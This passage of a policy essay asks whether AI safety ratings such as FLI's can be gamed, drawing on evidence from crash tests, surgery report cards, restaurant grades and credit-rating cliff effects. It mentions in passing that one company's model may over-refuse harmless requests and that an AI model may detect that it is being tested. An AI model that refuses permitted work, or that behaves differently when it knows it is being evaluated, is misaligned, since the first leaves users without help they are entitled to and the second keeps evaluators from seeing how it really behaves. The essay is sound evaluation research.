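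FLI counts open weights both for and against a company. One indicator measures whether a company prevents people from removing a model's safeguards by training it further, which a company can hardly do if it releases the weights of its best model. Under another indicator, on user privacy, FLI gives credit for weights that customers can run privately. Both indicators are in the Current Harms domain, and FLI lets each reviewer decide how much each indicator counts.

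Releasing open weights could also lower a company's benchmark scores. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00, and Mistral Large scored 0.17. But the two perfect scores came entirely from filters that blocked every attack before it reached the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without these filters. Artificial Analysis builds this difference into its safety index to simulate what a motivated attacker would face. It tests closed models through their developers' own services and open-weight models without safety classifiers. That is a sensible way to measure the risk of misuse, but it reveals little about how safe an open-weight model is at a bank that has added its own filters.

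Still, other companies that release the weights of their best models did better than Mistral on all four sets of benchmarks that FLI used.

| Benchmark | Mistral | DeepSeek | Z.ai | OpenAI (closed weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| TrustLLM | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Center for AI Safety (lower is better) | 69.3 | 60.2 | 54.5 | 42.3 |

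Z.ai even beat OpenAI on AIR-Bench 2024, an earlier version of the same refusal test. Z.ai's model may have scored well partly because it refuses too much, since it did badly on a test that includes harmless requests. But the table suggests that open weights alone do not explain Mistral's scores.

Mistral's open weights explain even less of its overall grade. Mistral got an F in five of the six domains and a D- in the other. If FLI had given it a C for Current Harms, the same as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, its overall score would have risen from 0.33 to at most 0.66, which is still an F. Mistral could also have published a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy and answered the survey while keeping its weights open, but it did none of these.

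### Do companies work to safety ratings?

There is much less evidence that companies game safety ratings than that they game leaderboards. There seems to be no public case of a company showing a safety rater one thing and giving its users another, as happened with Llama 4 on a leaderboard. No experiment like Singh and colleagues' has measured how far a company could raise its FLI grade without becoming safer.

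Companies pay some attention to their ratings. Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, and took the rise in participation as a sign "that they care". But Tegmark has an interest in the survey's success, and a company can care about a grade without gaming it.

Most of the nine companies still had no published whistleblowing policy in July 2026, and several had no safety framework. We would expect companies working hard for the score to collect these easy points first. Yet four had arranged outside tests of their models, which takes far more effort than publishing a policy they already have. The most likely explanation is that an FLI grade does not yet matter enough to most companies for them to game it. Companies had more reason to work on their Chatbot Arena score, because a high place there brings publicity and probably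 customers. The lack of gaming so far is therefore poor evidence of what companies would do if a contract depended on a safety grade.

A document that a company writes for a rating can also have consequences later. Stelling and colleagues note that under SB 53, a California law, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. From 2028, an Illinois law will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have met their framework obligations. An employee who reports a danger is also in a stronger position if the company has published a promise not to retaliate.

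The prospect of enforcement also gives companies a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. It would be hard to prove that a company had broken such a promise. But SaferAI gives vague commitments low marks, so a company that wanted a high score would have to make specific promises. Regulators could then hold the company to those promises, even if it made them only for the score.

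Working to a rating is also less of a problem when the rating covers things that are hard to fake. Under the two-task model, a company could still neglect unrated work, but the rated work would be worth having. For example, on independent review of safety evaluations, FLI asks who the reviewers are, whether they have conflicts of interest, how much data they can see and whether the company publishes their findings in full. A company that gave good answers to all of these questions only to raise its grade would still have let outsiders examine its tests and report what they found.

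## Studies of public grades in other fields

Public grades for cars, hospitals, restaurants and schools are much older than AI safety ratings. In some of these fields, researchers have measured something the grade left out, so we can see whether improvements extended beyond what was graded.

### Car crash tests

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by American car insurers, crash-tests new car models and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In 2012 it added a small overlap test, in which a quarter of the car's front hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour, as if the car had clipped a tree. IIHS tested only the driver's side, because every car has a driver but not always a passenger. According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 manufacturers then changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three quarters of these earned a good rating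 after the changes.

In 2016 IIHS crash-tested seven small SUVs with good ratings on the passenger's side. Only one performed well enough for a good rating on that side. The Toyota RAV4 did worst. Its cabin caved in by up to 13 inches more than in the driver's-side test, and its door came open.

Some of the difference between the two sides had innocent explanations. The parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals also brace the driver's footwell, so cars are never quite symmetrical. IIHS had also encouraged manufacturers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more models quickly. But incentives seem to have mattered too. IIHS ran its older moderate overlap test, in which 40% of the car's front hits the barrier, on the passenger side of the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V, and both did well enough for a good rating. Countries that drive on the left run that test with the driver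 on the right, so a company that sells worldwide has a reason to strengthen both sides for it. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, and nobody had been testing the passenger side in that kind of crash, in which the RAV4 did badly.

IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017 and required a good or acceptable result for its top award. In 2022 it extended the moderate overlap test to the back seat by adding a second dummy behind the driver.

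| Vehicles | Existing rating | Result for the newly tested seat |
|---|---|---|
| 7 small SUVs, June 2016 | All good for the driver | Front passenger: 1 good, 3 acceptable, 2 marginal, 1 poor |
| 13 midsize cars, October 2017 | All good for the driver | Front passenger: 10 good, 1 acceptable, 2 marginal |
| 15 small SUVs, December 2022 | All good for the driver | Back seat: 2 good, 1 acceptable, 3 marginal, 9 poor |
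| 2025 models tested by March 2025 | Not reported | Back seat: about 60% good or acceptable |

The first two rows cover different vehicles, the 2016 SUVs and the midsize cars, so they don't measure progress in the same models. In IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017), Becky Mueller, the engineer who oversaw the test, says some manufacturers had clearly paid attention to the 2016 results. Many of the cars had better passenger airbags, although these also seemed designed for a test the US government was considering. By 2023, almost every vehicle IIHS tested earned a good rating on both sides.

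Protection in the back seat had fallen behind in much the same way. In cars from 2007 onward, a belted passenger in the back was 46% more likely to be fatally injured than one in the front, according to IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* (2022). Manufacturers had put airbags and advanced seat belts in the front and often left them out of the back. Some caught up after IIHS introduced the new test. The Hyundai Sonata got the lowest rating in 2023 entirely because of its back seat, and Hyundai then fitted rear belts that tighten at the start of a crash and loosen slightly a moment later (Michigan Public, 2026).

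IIHS stresses that the front seat had become safer, not that the back seat had become more dangerous. In the two-task model, performance on the unrated task can fall as performance on the rated task rises, but here back-seat safety seems to have stayed the same, so total safety rose.

Better ratings are also associated with a lower risk of death. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) compares drivers in frontal crashes between 2012 and 2020, adjusting for vehicle type and weight and for driver characteristics. Drivers of vehicles rated good were 12% less likely to die than drivers of vehicles rated poor. The benefit in small overlap crashes is probably larger, because federal data do not identify those crashes and the study had to include all frontal ones. IIHS was evaluating its own test, and manufacturers that do well on it may also build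 safer cars in other ways. Still, no AI safety rating has comparable evidence that better grades go with less harm.

### Heart surgery report cards

Hospitals have some choice over which patients they operate on, whereas carmakers cannot choose which crash tests IIHS runs on their cars. In December 1990 New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. It added death rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both hospital and surgeon rates that November. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon usually knows more about a patient than a state database records.

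Suppose 100 people need a bypass. For 80 of them the operation carries a 2% risk of death, and for the other 20 the risk is 10%, but the database does not record the difference. If the hospital operates on everyone, it should expect 3.6 deaths and a published death rate of 3.6%. If it turns away the 20 sicker patients, its published rate falls to 2%. But if those 20 have a 20% risk of dying without surgery, expected deaths among the 100 rise to 5.6.

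*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) looks for this effect in records from 1987 to 1994 of Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. It compares changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states, both for patients who had bypass surgery and for all elderly patients admitted with a heart attack. Hospitals have little choice about whom to admit with a heart attack, so the heart attack group includes people whom surgeons might have turned away.

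Dranove and colleagues used each patient's hospital costs in the previous year to measure earlier illness. After the report cards, these costs fell by 4 to 5% among bypass patients relative to other states, but did not fall among heart attack patients, so surgeons were apparently operating on healthier people. Heart attack patients became 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points more likely to have a bypass within a year, from a base of 13%, but the whole increase was among the healthier patients.

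Those healthier patients did not measurably benefit from the extra operations. Sicker patients had more readmissions for heart failure (up about 2.3 percentage points, on a base of 9.4%) and more repeat heart attacks (up about 0.5 points, on a base of 5.5%). Hospital spending rose for both groups.

Earlier studies by Hannan and colleagues (1994) and Peterson and colleagues (1998) had found instead that New York's report cards greatly improved care. Dranove and colleagues got roughly the same result when they counted only patients who had the operation, as the report cards did. Those patients' deaths within a year fell by about 1 percentage point. But among all heart attack patients, deaths rose by about 0.45 points on a base of 33%, though the evidence for this rise was marginal.

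Some of the benefits were probably real. Dranove and colleagues cite evidence that hospitals with poor results changed how they treated patients and those with good results gained market share. They also found that sicker heart attack patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better able to treat them. But in a survey they cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier patients.

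The evidence of harm also calls for caution. When Dranove and colleagues allowed New York and Pennsylvania to have their own long-term trend, the changes in treatment disappeared but the worse outcomes remained, so it is less certain that turning patients away caused the harm. The data also cover at most the first four years, and improvements in surgeons' skills could take longer.

Dranove and colleagues suggest grading hospitals on all patients with a given illness, because hospitals would then gain less by avoiding an operation. California and Wisconsin already graded hospitals this way. In those states, they found no robust sign that hospitals selected patients, and heart failure among heart attack patients fell by 0.6 points relative to states without report cards. The two states' report cards also used less detailed medical data, so the grading method alone may not explain the difference.

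### Restaurant hygiene grades

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Within a month the county had passed a law under which restaurants would display a letter grade from their health inspection in the window. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that the grades raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the law, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score, but afterwards an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B.

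Higher scores could simply mean that inspectors had become more lenient, so Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions for food-related illnesses, which inspectors did not grade. Admissions fell by about 20% in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. The 2003 study became a standard example of disclosure that works, and nearly 30 places around the world later adopted restaurant grades.

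Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, checked the result with more years of hospital data and with illness reports from doctors and laboratories. They found that Southern California had been recovering from the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history, which investigators linked mainly to eggs from a single ranch. Orange County, next to Los Angeles, never introduced grades, but its salmonella cases fell just as much.

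| Salmonella cases per 100,000 people | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles County (grades from January 1998) | 25.2 | 23.6 | 21.0 | 20.0 | 16.1 | 11.8 |
| Orange County (no grades) | 24.8 | 25.5 | 21.0 | 20.3 | 12.0 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then ran Jin and Leslie's calculation on the rest of Southern California, as if that region had introduced grades in 1998, and found an "effect" of about the same size. When they compared Los Angeles with its neighbors and let food-related and other digestive illnesses follow separate trends, the estimated effect of grades shrank from a drop of about a quarter to almost nothing.

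In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) accept that hospital admissions in Los Angeles did not fall significantly more than in the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the Los Angeles grades may have improved hygiene in neighboring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, find this implausible. The calculation shows the full effect across ten counties in the first three months of 1998, when inspectors could not yet have visited most of Los Angeles's roughly 20,000 restaurants. Also, the decline had started in 1994. On this evidence, the outbreak is the better explanation.

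The benefit to health is in doubt. Neither side disputes that customers responded to the grades, and Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the rise in inspection scores. Grades may still improve health elsewhere. Firestone and Hedberg (2018), in *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections, New York, New York, USA*, found that after New York City introduced letter grades, its salmonella infections fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state. But this comparison also relies on one city, where something else could have changed at the same time.

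Restaurant grades may have a weak effect on illness because inspections measure risk poorly. *Restaurant Inspection Scores and Foodborne Disease* (Jones, Pavlin and colleagues, 2004) examined 167,574 inspections in Tennessee. Restaurants with outbreaks had about the same average score as those without, and none of the 12 most common violations was a critical hazard. Inspectors' average scores ranged from 69 to 92, so a restaurant's result could depend heavily on who inspected it.

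Los Angeles had thousands of restaurants, a clear starting date and an outcome that inspectors didn't control. Even so, for 16 years the leading study credited the grades with an improvement that probably came from the end of an outbreak. The same mistake would be much easier to make when studying AI ratings, where there are only nine companies and several new laws.

### Nursing homes and law schools

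Inspectors and crash testers gather their own evidence, but the US government's star ratings for nursing homes have relied more on what the homes report. A home receives one to five stars based on health inspections, staffing and measures of how its residents are doing. Outsiders conduct the inspections, but homes used to report their own staffing and still supply much of the data on residents.

In 2018 the government replaced the self-reported staffing figures with payroll records that it can audit. Williams, Zheng and White (2019), in *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes*, used these records to study about 15,650 homes. The homes averaged 3.85 hours of care per resident per day. Staffing was 17% lower at weekends, which works out at roughly 3.4 hours against 4.0 on weekdays, and registered nurse staffing was 38% lower. Daily payroll records show this gap, which a home could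 hide by reporting a single typical figure.

Homes with more staff on the payroll tended to do better in health inspections. This suggests that the payroll figures carry some information about quality, although well-funded homes may do better at both. Williams and colleagues did not compare the payroll records with the earlier self-reports, so their results do not show how much homes had exaggerated their staffing. In July 2022 the government made major changes to the staffing rating that the payroll records had made possible, according to *Incorporating staffing instability in the nursing home Five-Star Staffing Composite*.

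Payroll records are harder to fake than survey answers because a nursing home needs them to pay its staff. AI companies keep similar records for their own purposes. For example, FLI asks companies about outside testing in its survey, and access logs would show how long testers had to use a model. A rater would need the company's permission or a legal right to see those logs.

American law schools supply numbers used to rank them in *U.S. News & World Report*. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed people at these schools about the rankings. They use the term "reactivity" for the way people change their behavior because someone is measuring them. *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021) discusses reactivity alongside commensuration, which means turning different qualities into a common number. A ranking puts schools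 with different aims on the same scale, so a school that wants to rise has to pursue the qualities the ranking measures.

One form of reactivity is moving money. *Rating the Rankings* (2009), an article on this research, describes schools spending heavily to improve their numbers, whether or not the spending has educational merit. The article blames much of this on the use of ranks, since one school can rise only if another falls. FLI grades companies against an absolute standard, so one can rise without another falling, but readers can still put the companies in order. Another form of reactivity is changing people's jobs. A careers office might spend its time tracing graduates to record that they have jobs, which helps the ranking, and have less time to help students find work.

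*U.S. News* and the American Bar Association tightened their rules on law schools' job figures, so that a graduate working in a beauty salon no longer counted the same as one at a law firm. But GSRA's *Engines of Anxiety* (2016) reports that Sauder called it "a continual game" in which schools find ways around each improvement. The interviews are good evidence of how schools responded, but they can't show whether students learned less, because that would require a separate measure of legal education.

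### How the AI ratings compare

Crash tests have the best record of these cases. IIHS produces the evidence itself, measures something close to the injuries it wants to prevent, and changes the test when most cars pass. It has retired several tests (IIHS, October 2025). It dropped the roof strength test in 2022, after the government had adopted a similar standard, and replaced the original moderate overlap test with a version that includes the back seat. When IIHS made the new version a requirement for both of its awards in 2025, the number of winning models fell from 71 to 48 (IIHS, March 2025).

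The other cases suggest that none of these features is enough on its own. Deaths after surgery are hard to fake and matter a great deal, but surgeons could influence whose deaths counted. Restaurant inspectors collected their own evidence, but their scores were only weakly related to outbreaks. *U.S. News* changed its rules, but schools still supplied the figures.

| AI rating | Who produces the evidence | What it measures | Whether the test has changed |
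|---|---|---|---|
| FLI | Mostly the companies | Mostly practices and policies, with some benchmark results | Yes, FLI has added indicators |
| SaferAI | The companies | Written commitments | It changed which documents it reads |
| FMTI | Mostly the companies | Disclosure | Yes, most indicators were new or revised in 2025 |
| AI Lab Watch | Mostly the companies, through public documents | Companies' safety actions | Its author rebuilt it in 2025 |
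| FAR.AI | The rater | The cost of defeating a model's safeguards | Too new to tell |
| Artificial Analysis | The rater | Responses to harmful and harmless requests | Too new to tell |

None of the AI ratings clearly has all three features. FLI and the FMTI change their indicators often, but as long as companies supply most of the evidence, the ratings could become the game Sauder described. A company that publishes more has improved by the FMTI's standards, and the problem comes only when readers treat its score as a measure of safety.

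FAR.AI's leaderboard most resembles a crash test, because the cost of a successful attack is directly relevant to misuse. Attackers will find new methods, so the test will have to change to stay useful. An AI model, unlike a car, may also detect that it is being tested.

AI companies also have some control over what a rater sees. They can decline a survey, or use a model internally without releasing it, so that tests of public models miss it. This resembles the surgeons' choice of patients, and a rater could respond as Dranove and colleagues propose, by covering every model a company uses, not only those it sells. Companies have not given any of these raters the access this would require.

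If AI companies respond as carmakers did, they will improve the safeguards that FAR.AI tests, and other risks will get less attention until someone tests those too. IIHS knew to add the back seat to its tests because crash records showed that passengers were dying there. AI raters have no such record, so they have to decide what to test next largely by judgment.

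## Credit ratings in financial rules: evidence of cliff effects

Since the 1930s, many American investors have had to act on credit ratings. Agencies such as Moody's and Standard and Poor's (S&P) grade bonds, which are loans that investors can trade, from AAA down to D. Bonds rated BBB- or higher are investment grade, and those rated BB+ or lower are speculative grade, also called high yield or junk. Only one step, or notch, separates BBB- from BB+, but financial rules often treat the two very differently. This can produce a cliff effect, in which a small change in rating across a cut-off has much larger consequences than the same change elsewhere on the scale.

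Cliff effects are hard to measure because a downgrade usually comes with bad news about the company. If its bonds then fall in price, investors may be reacting to the news, the rule or both.

### How ratings entered the law

John Moody published the first public bond ratings in 1909 and sold them to investors in printed manuals. Regulators began using ratings in the Depression. In 1931 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, let banks value bonds rated Baa (Moody's equivalent of BBB) or higher at cost, but made them partly write down lower-rated bonds. On 15 February 1936 it barred banks from buying bonds that at least two of the four rating manuals classed as speculative. About half of the bonds traded on the New York Stock Exchange became ineligible for banks to buy.

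Regulators of insurers and pension funds adopted their own rules, according to *A Brief History of Credit Rating Agencies* from the Mercatus Center, a research center that favors free markets. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) decided to use ratings to set how much capital brokers needed to hold against their bonds. It worried that a bogus agency might sell AAA ratings to anyone who paid, so it recognised only Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Other regulators then relied on the SEC's list, and an agency not on it had little to offer companies that wanted to sell bonds to regulated investors.

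By the 2000s, an American life insurer needed more than three times as much capital for a BB bond as for a BBB bond. Investors with rating-based limits held more than half of all corporate bonds.

### The regulatory licence

In *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (Partnoy, 1999), the law professor Frank Partnoy argued that rating agencies had become more profitable since the mid-1970s even though their ratings had become less informative. In his view, the agencies had moved from selling mainly information to selling what he called a regulatory licence, meaning the legal privileges that come with a rating whether or not the rating is any good.

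Under the rules for mortgage-backed securities, a bank needed capital equal to 1.6% of the value of a security rated AA or better, but 4% for one with a lower rating. On a holding of $100 million, the higher rating reduced the required capital from $4 million to $1.6 million, even if the bank thought the rating was wrong. Thomas McGuire, an executive at Moody's, complained in a 1995 speech that because of such rules, companies were paying for "a license from a government" instead of credibility with investors.

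Partnoy argued that ratings added little information, citing surprises such as the default of Orange County, California, and downgrades that often came after a borrower had already disclosed its problems. In October 1998 the credit quality of most bonds fell sharply, but most ratings stayed the same. Investors could learn more from a bond's credit spread, the extra yearly return they demand for holding it instead of a government bond.

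The usual reply to Partnoy is that ratings predict defaults. He cites a study covering 1900 to 1943 in which 10% of Moody's Aaa debt defaulted, compared with over 40% of Ba debt. He answers that ratings match defaults partly because agencies correct them late, and that downgrades can themselves hurt borrowers.

More recent data support the reply, at least for the two largest agencies. *Tiebreaker* (Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann, 2009) found that credit spreads rose by about 8 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) with a Moody's downgrade and 17 with an S&P downgrade. Spreads moved with these agencies' ratings across the whole scale, including at ratings far from the investment-grade line, where fewer rules apply. Both agencies' ratings also helped predict defaults over the next year. A rating can therefore be both information and a licence, and the question is how much the licence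 adds.

### Separating the rule from the information

The 1936 bank rule is a good test because it came as a surprise. At the time, investors, not companies, paid for ratings, and few loan contracts had rating triggers. *Costs of Rating-Contingent Regulation* (Bernstein, 2017) compares companies with bonds above the new line to companies with bonds below it. Over the six trading days after the rule, shares in companies that depended on speculative-grade borrowing lost about 4% after adjusting for market movements. Yields on speculative bonds rose by 12 to 25 basis points relative to investment-grade ones. Among companies with bonds on both sides of the line, the speculative bonds did worse, though the evidence from this small group is weaker.

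Another test came in 2003, when the SEC recognised a fourth agency, the Canadian firm Dominion Bond Rating Service (DBRS). DBRS had been rating bonds for years, and recognition made its existing ratings count under American rules. Kisgen and Strahan (2010) looked at bonds that DBRS rated differently from the other agencies. After recognition, yields moved toward the level the DBRS rating implied, by about 39 basis points per notch, and the effect was larger near the investment-grade line. Recognition may also have led investors to trust DBRS more, but greater trust alone would not explain why the effect was larger near that line.

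Bongaerts and colleagues studied the third rating that many companies buy from Fitch. The most common rule classified a bond with two ratings by the lower one and a bond with three by the middle one. If Moody's and S&P disagreed about whether a bond was investment grade, it therefore counted as junk unless Fitch rated it investment grade.

*Tiebreaker: Certification and Multiple Credit Ratings* uses bond trades from July 2002 to December 2008. On average, adding a Fitch rating made no measurable difference to a bond's credit spread. But where Moody's and S&P disagreed about whether a bond was investment grade or junk, the spread was about 41 basis points lower when Fitch rated it investment grade than when Fitch rated it junk. On a $500 million bond, that is about $2 million a year in interest. Companies choose whether to request a Fitch rating, so those that do may differ from the rest.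 Still, if Fitch's ratings had given investors new information, spreads should also have responded for bonds away from the investment-grade boundary.

Private rules can have the same effect as laws. The investment bank Lehman Brothers ran bond indexes that fund managers used as benchmarks, and its investment-grade index used the lower of the Moody's and S&P ratings. In January 2005 Lehman announced that from July it would use the middle rating of Moody's, S&P and Fitch. The change made 57 junk bonds investment grade for Lehman's purposes, although no agency had changed its rating and the bonds' legal status stayed the same.

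*Rating-Based Investment Practices and Bond Market Segmentation* (Chen, Lookman and colleagues, 2014) found that these bonds' yields fell by 21 basis points around the announcement, after allowing for market movements. That was about half the usual gap between BBB- and BB+ bonds. By July the fall had reached 64 basis points, though other events had more time to affect prices by then. Insurers and investment-grade mutual funds bought the bonds. Some of the 57 bonds were too small to join the index but gained about as much as the others, so buying by funds that copy the index cannot have been the only cause. Many managers had apparently adopted Lehman's definition of investment grade.

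Chen and colleagues also found that Fitch's tie-breaking effect grew stronger after Lehman's announcement, so part of the 41 basis points may come from private practice rather than regulation. This fits *A hard nut to crack*, in which Mennillo and Sinclair argue that the agencies' authority depends on how investors and officials think about ratings, and that Partnoy's licence theory misses this. A cut-off can move prices without a law behind it, though the 1936 and DBRS studies show that legal rules matter too.

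### How companies behave near a cut-off

In early 1936 Jones & Laughlin Steel planned to sell $40 million of bonds. Two leading agencies rated the bonds just below the new cutoff for banks, and the company postponed the sale. A month later it sold only $30 million of bonds and received a Baa rating. The smaller debt probably made the bonds safer, so this was not simply a trick to get a better rating. But the company may have given up $10 million of worthwhile investment to get the higher rating.

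Other companies seem to have made similar choices. Bernstein found that after the rule, share prices became about 10% less volatile at companies that relied on speculative-grade borrowing. The drop was in company-specific volatility, which suggests that these companies were taking fewer risks.

Modern companies also borrow with their ratings in mind. *Credit ratings and capital structure* (Kisgen, 2006) found that, from 1986 to 2001, American companies close to an upgrade or downgrade issued less debt relative to equity than other companies did. *Do Firms Target Credit Ratings or Leverage Levels?* (Kisgen, 2009) found that in the year after a downgrade, companies issued 1.5 to 2% less debt relative to equity, as a share of their assets. Companies that had fallen to speculative grade were about twice as likely as others to reduce their debt.

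These patterns could also arise because companies near a downgrade have other reasons to be careful. *The Real and Financial Effects of Credit Ratings* (Kisgen, 2018) comes closer to isolating the effect of ratings by studying changes in the rater's method. Moody's adjusts the debt figures that companies report before it rates them, and it changed its method for doing this in 2006. Companies changed their borrowing and investment in response in 2007, although the new method had not altered what they owed. Across Kisgen's data, such adjustments mattered most to companies near the investment-grade line and those with rating triggers in their bonds.

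Since the 2008 financial crisis, S&P has also told many companies what could lead to a downgrade. For example, S&P might warn in a report that it could lower a company's rating if debt rises above four times yearly earnings. *The Determinants and Consequences of Financial Thresholds in Credit Ratings* (Huang, Ozel and Wang, 2025) collects these thresholds for two ratios, debt to earnings and cash flow to debt, from more than 20,000 reports published between 2008 and 2020.

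Huang and colleagues found noticeably more companies just inside the thresholds than just outside them, though the evidence was weaker for the debt-to-earnings ratio. If companies ignored the thresholds, the two groups should be about the same size. When the researchers replaced the real thresholds with average values for each industry and rating, the bunching disappeared. Companies with tight thresholds borrowed less, and their sales and earnings improved more over the following year, which suggests they did more than adjust their accounting.

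S&P's thresholds produce fairly mild cliff effects. About 32% of breaches led to a downgrade or a more negative outlook within 12 months, compared with 18% of all cases. S&P still used its own judgment, so a company that narrowly missed a threshold had a fair chance of keeping its rating. A law or contract that relies on ratings mechanically does not allow for such judgment.

### Forced selling after a downgrade

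The 1936 rule stopped banks from buying speculative bonds but let them keep the ones they had. In 1989 Congress barred savings institutions from holding junk bonds, so they had to sell the large amounts they owned. The Mercatus Center blames the ban for the slump in junk-bond prices that followed. This may overstate the ban's effect, because Drexel Burnham Lambert, the bank that dominated the junk-bond market, was collapsing at about the same time.

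A bond that falls from investment grade to junk is called a fallen angel. The European Central Bank's *Understanding what happens when "angels fall"* (2020) explains that a downgrade can force many funds to sell because they have promised their clients not to hold junk. Insurers may keep such bonds but need more capital against them. If many holders sell at once, the price may fall below what the bond is worth, because the usual buyers face the same rules.

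Ellul, Jotikasthira and Lundblad (2009), in *Regulatory Pressure and Fire Sales in the Corporate Bond Markets*, looked for evidence of forced selling in 1,179 bonds that were downgraded to junk between 2001 and 2005. A price that falls because of forced selling should recover once new buyers arrive, whereas one that falls only because the downgrade revealed bad news should stay down. After adjusting for market movements, the typical bond lost more than 11% in three weeks and had regained most of that by the sixteenth week.

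The insurers with the least spare capital were the most likely to sell. Bonds widely held by these insurers lost over 14% in five weeks, while those held by better-capitalised insurers lost less than 8%. Ellul and colleagues saw no comparable fall and recovery in bonds that dropped a grade but stayed above the investment-grade line. A later version of the study, *Regulatory Pressure and Fire Sales in the Corporate Bond Market* (2011), reports larger price effects when the insurance industry was in trouble and other buyers were short of capital.

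Other researchers doubt that forced selling matters much. Ambrose, Cai and Helwege (2010), in *Fallen Angels and Price Pressure*, found little price pressure once they had separated it from the effect of the news in the downgrade. They had earlier shown that insurers sold more than usual around a downgrade but kept most of their holdings. Ellul and colleagues accept that the sales were modest, but reply that even modest sales can move prices in a market with few buyers. The recovery in prices is good evidence for their view, but nobody can observe a bond's true value, and prices could also recover because investors had overreacted to the news.

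The effect may also have weakened. Moody's studied nearly 700 companies worldwide that were downgraded to junk between 2000 and 2020, and found that the downgrades moved bond prices less in later years than in the early 2000s (Investment Executive, *When bond ratings slip, investors shrug*). Moody's has an interest in showing that its downgrades do little damage, but the finding is plausible, since more investors may have learned to buy newly downgraded bonds while they were cheap.

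### AIG in September 2008

The insurance group AIG suffered a much larger cliff effect. One of its units had sold credit default swaps, contracts that promised to cover other firms' losses on debt. About $80 billion of these covered packages of mortgages and other loans, many of them subprime. When the packages lost market value, AIG had to hand over collateral, cash or securities that the other firm could keep if AIG failed to pay. The amount also depended on AIG's own credit rating.

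A hypothetical swap covers $1 billion of loans that are now worth $700 million, a loss of $300 million. The contract might let AIG leave the first $100 million of that loss unsecured while it was rated AA-, but none of it at A-. A downgrade from AA- to A- would then raise the collateral AIG had to post from $200 million to $300 million, even though the value of the loans had not changed.

| Date in 2008 | Event | Amount |
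|---|---|---|
| January to June | AIG's net loss | $13.2 billion |
| 15 September | Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy. S&P cuts AIG from AA- to A-, Moody's from Aa3 to A2 and Fitch from AA- to A. | |
| After the downgrades | AIG's estimate of the extra collateral and other payments it would soon owe | More than $20 billion |
| 16 September | Banks fail to arrange a private loan | $75 billion |
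| 16 September | The Federal Reserve agrees to lend to AIG, and the government takes a 79.9% stake | Up to $85 billion |
| 15 days after the downgrades | What the unit actually had to pay out | About $32 billion |

AIG's new ratings were all still well inside investment grade. The cut-offs that mattered were in its private contracts, several notches above the investment-grade line that banks and insurers watched.

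AIG was already in trouble before the downgrades. It had been handing over collateral for months as the mortgage packages lost value, and in its 2008 annual report it attributed the $32 billion to market movements as well as the downgrades. Firms that had borrowed securities from AIG were also returning them and asking for their cash back. But the downgrades made billions of dollars due within days, when almost nobody would lend, and so added to the risk they described, as in Manso's model.

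### What carries over to AI companies

The Lehman index suggests that an AI safety rating could have a cliff effect without any law. If a few large customers refused to buy from companies below a certain grade, others might copy the cut-off because it was easy to defend. AIG's contracts suggest that a rater may also not know what depends on its grades. FLI could lower a company's grade by one step without knowing that the company had promised a customer or an insurer that it would keep the higher one.

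We would also expect companies just below a cut-off to work hardest on their scores. Whether this made them safer would depend on what the rating measured. A company that borrows less is less likely to default, so lenders gain some protection even if its only aim is a better credit rating. But an AI developer that publishes a policy to reach a safety grade may not have reduced any danger.

The biggest difference between credit ratings and AI safety ratings is that credit raters can check thousands of ratings against later defaults. If each of the nine companies FLI grades had a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, there would be a 64% chance of seeing none in five years. If the risk were twice as high, that chance would still be 40%. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be little evidence of whether the grades were right. Smaller incidents are more common, but they can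 help check the grades only if the companies that have more of them are also more likely to cause a catastrophe.

AI safety also has no equivalent of a credit spread, because no market prices the chance that an AI company causes a catastrophe. Partnoy wanted regulators to use spreads in place of ratings, and most of the studies of cut-offs use them to measure what a rule costs. A buyer who distrusts a safety rating has no market price to use instead, and researchers who wanted to measure a cliff effect would have to look at which contracts companies won and lost.

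Replacing an AI supplier also takes longer than selling a bond. An investor can usually sell a bond within a day by accepting the price on offer, while a business that has built an AI model into its products has to choose another supplier, adapt its software and test everything again. If a rule made customers drop a supplier as soon as its grade fell, they would bear much of the cost and would probably press for exemptions. A rule could instead cover only new contracts, as the 1936 rule covered only new purchases.

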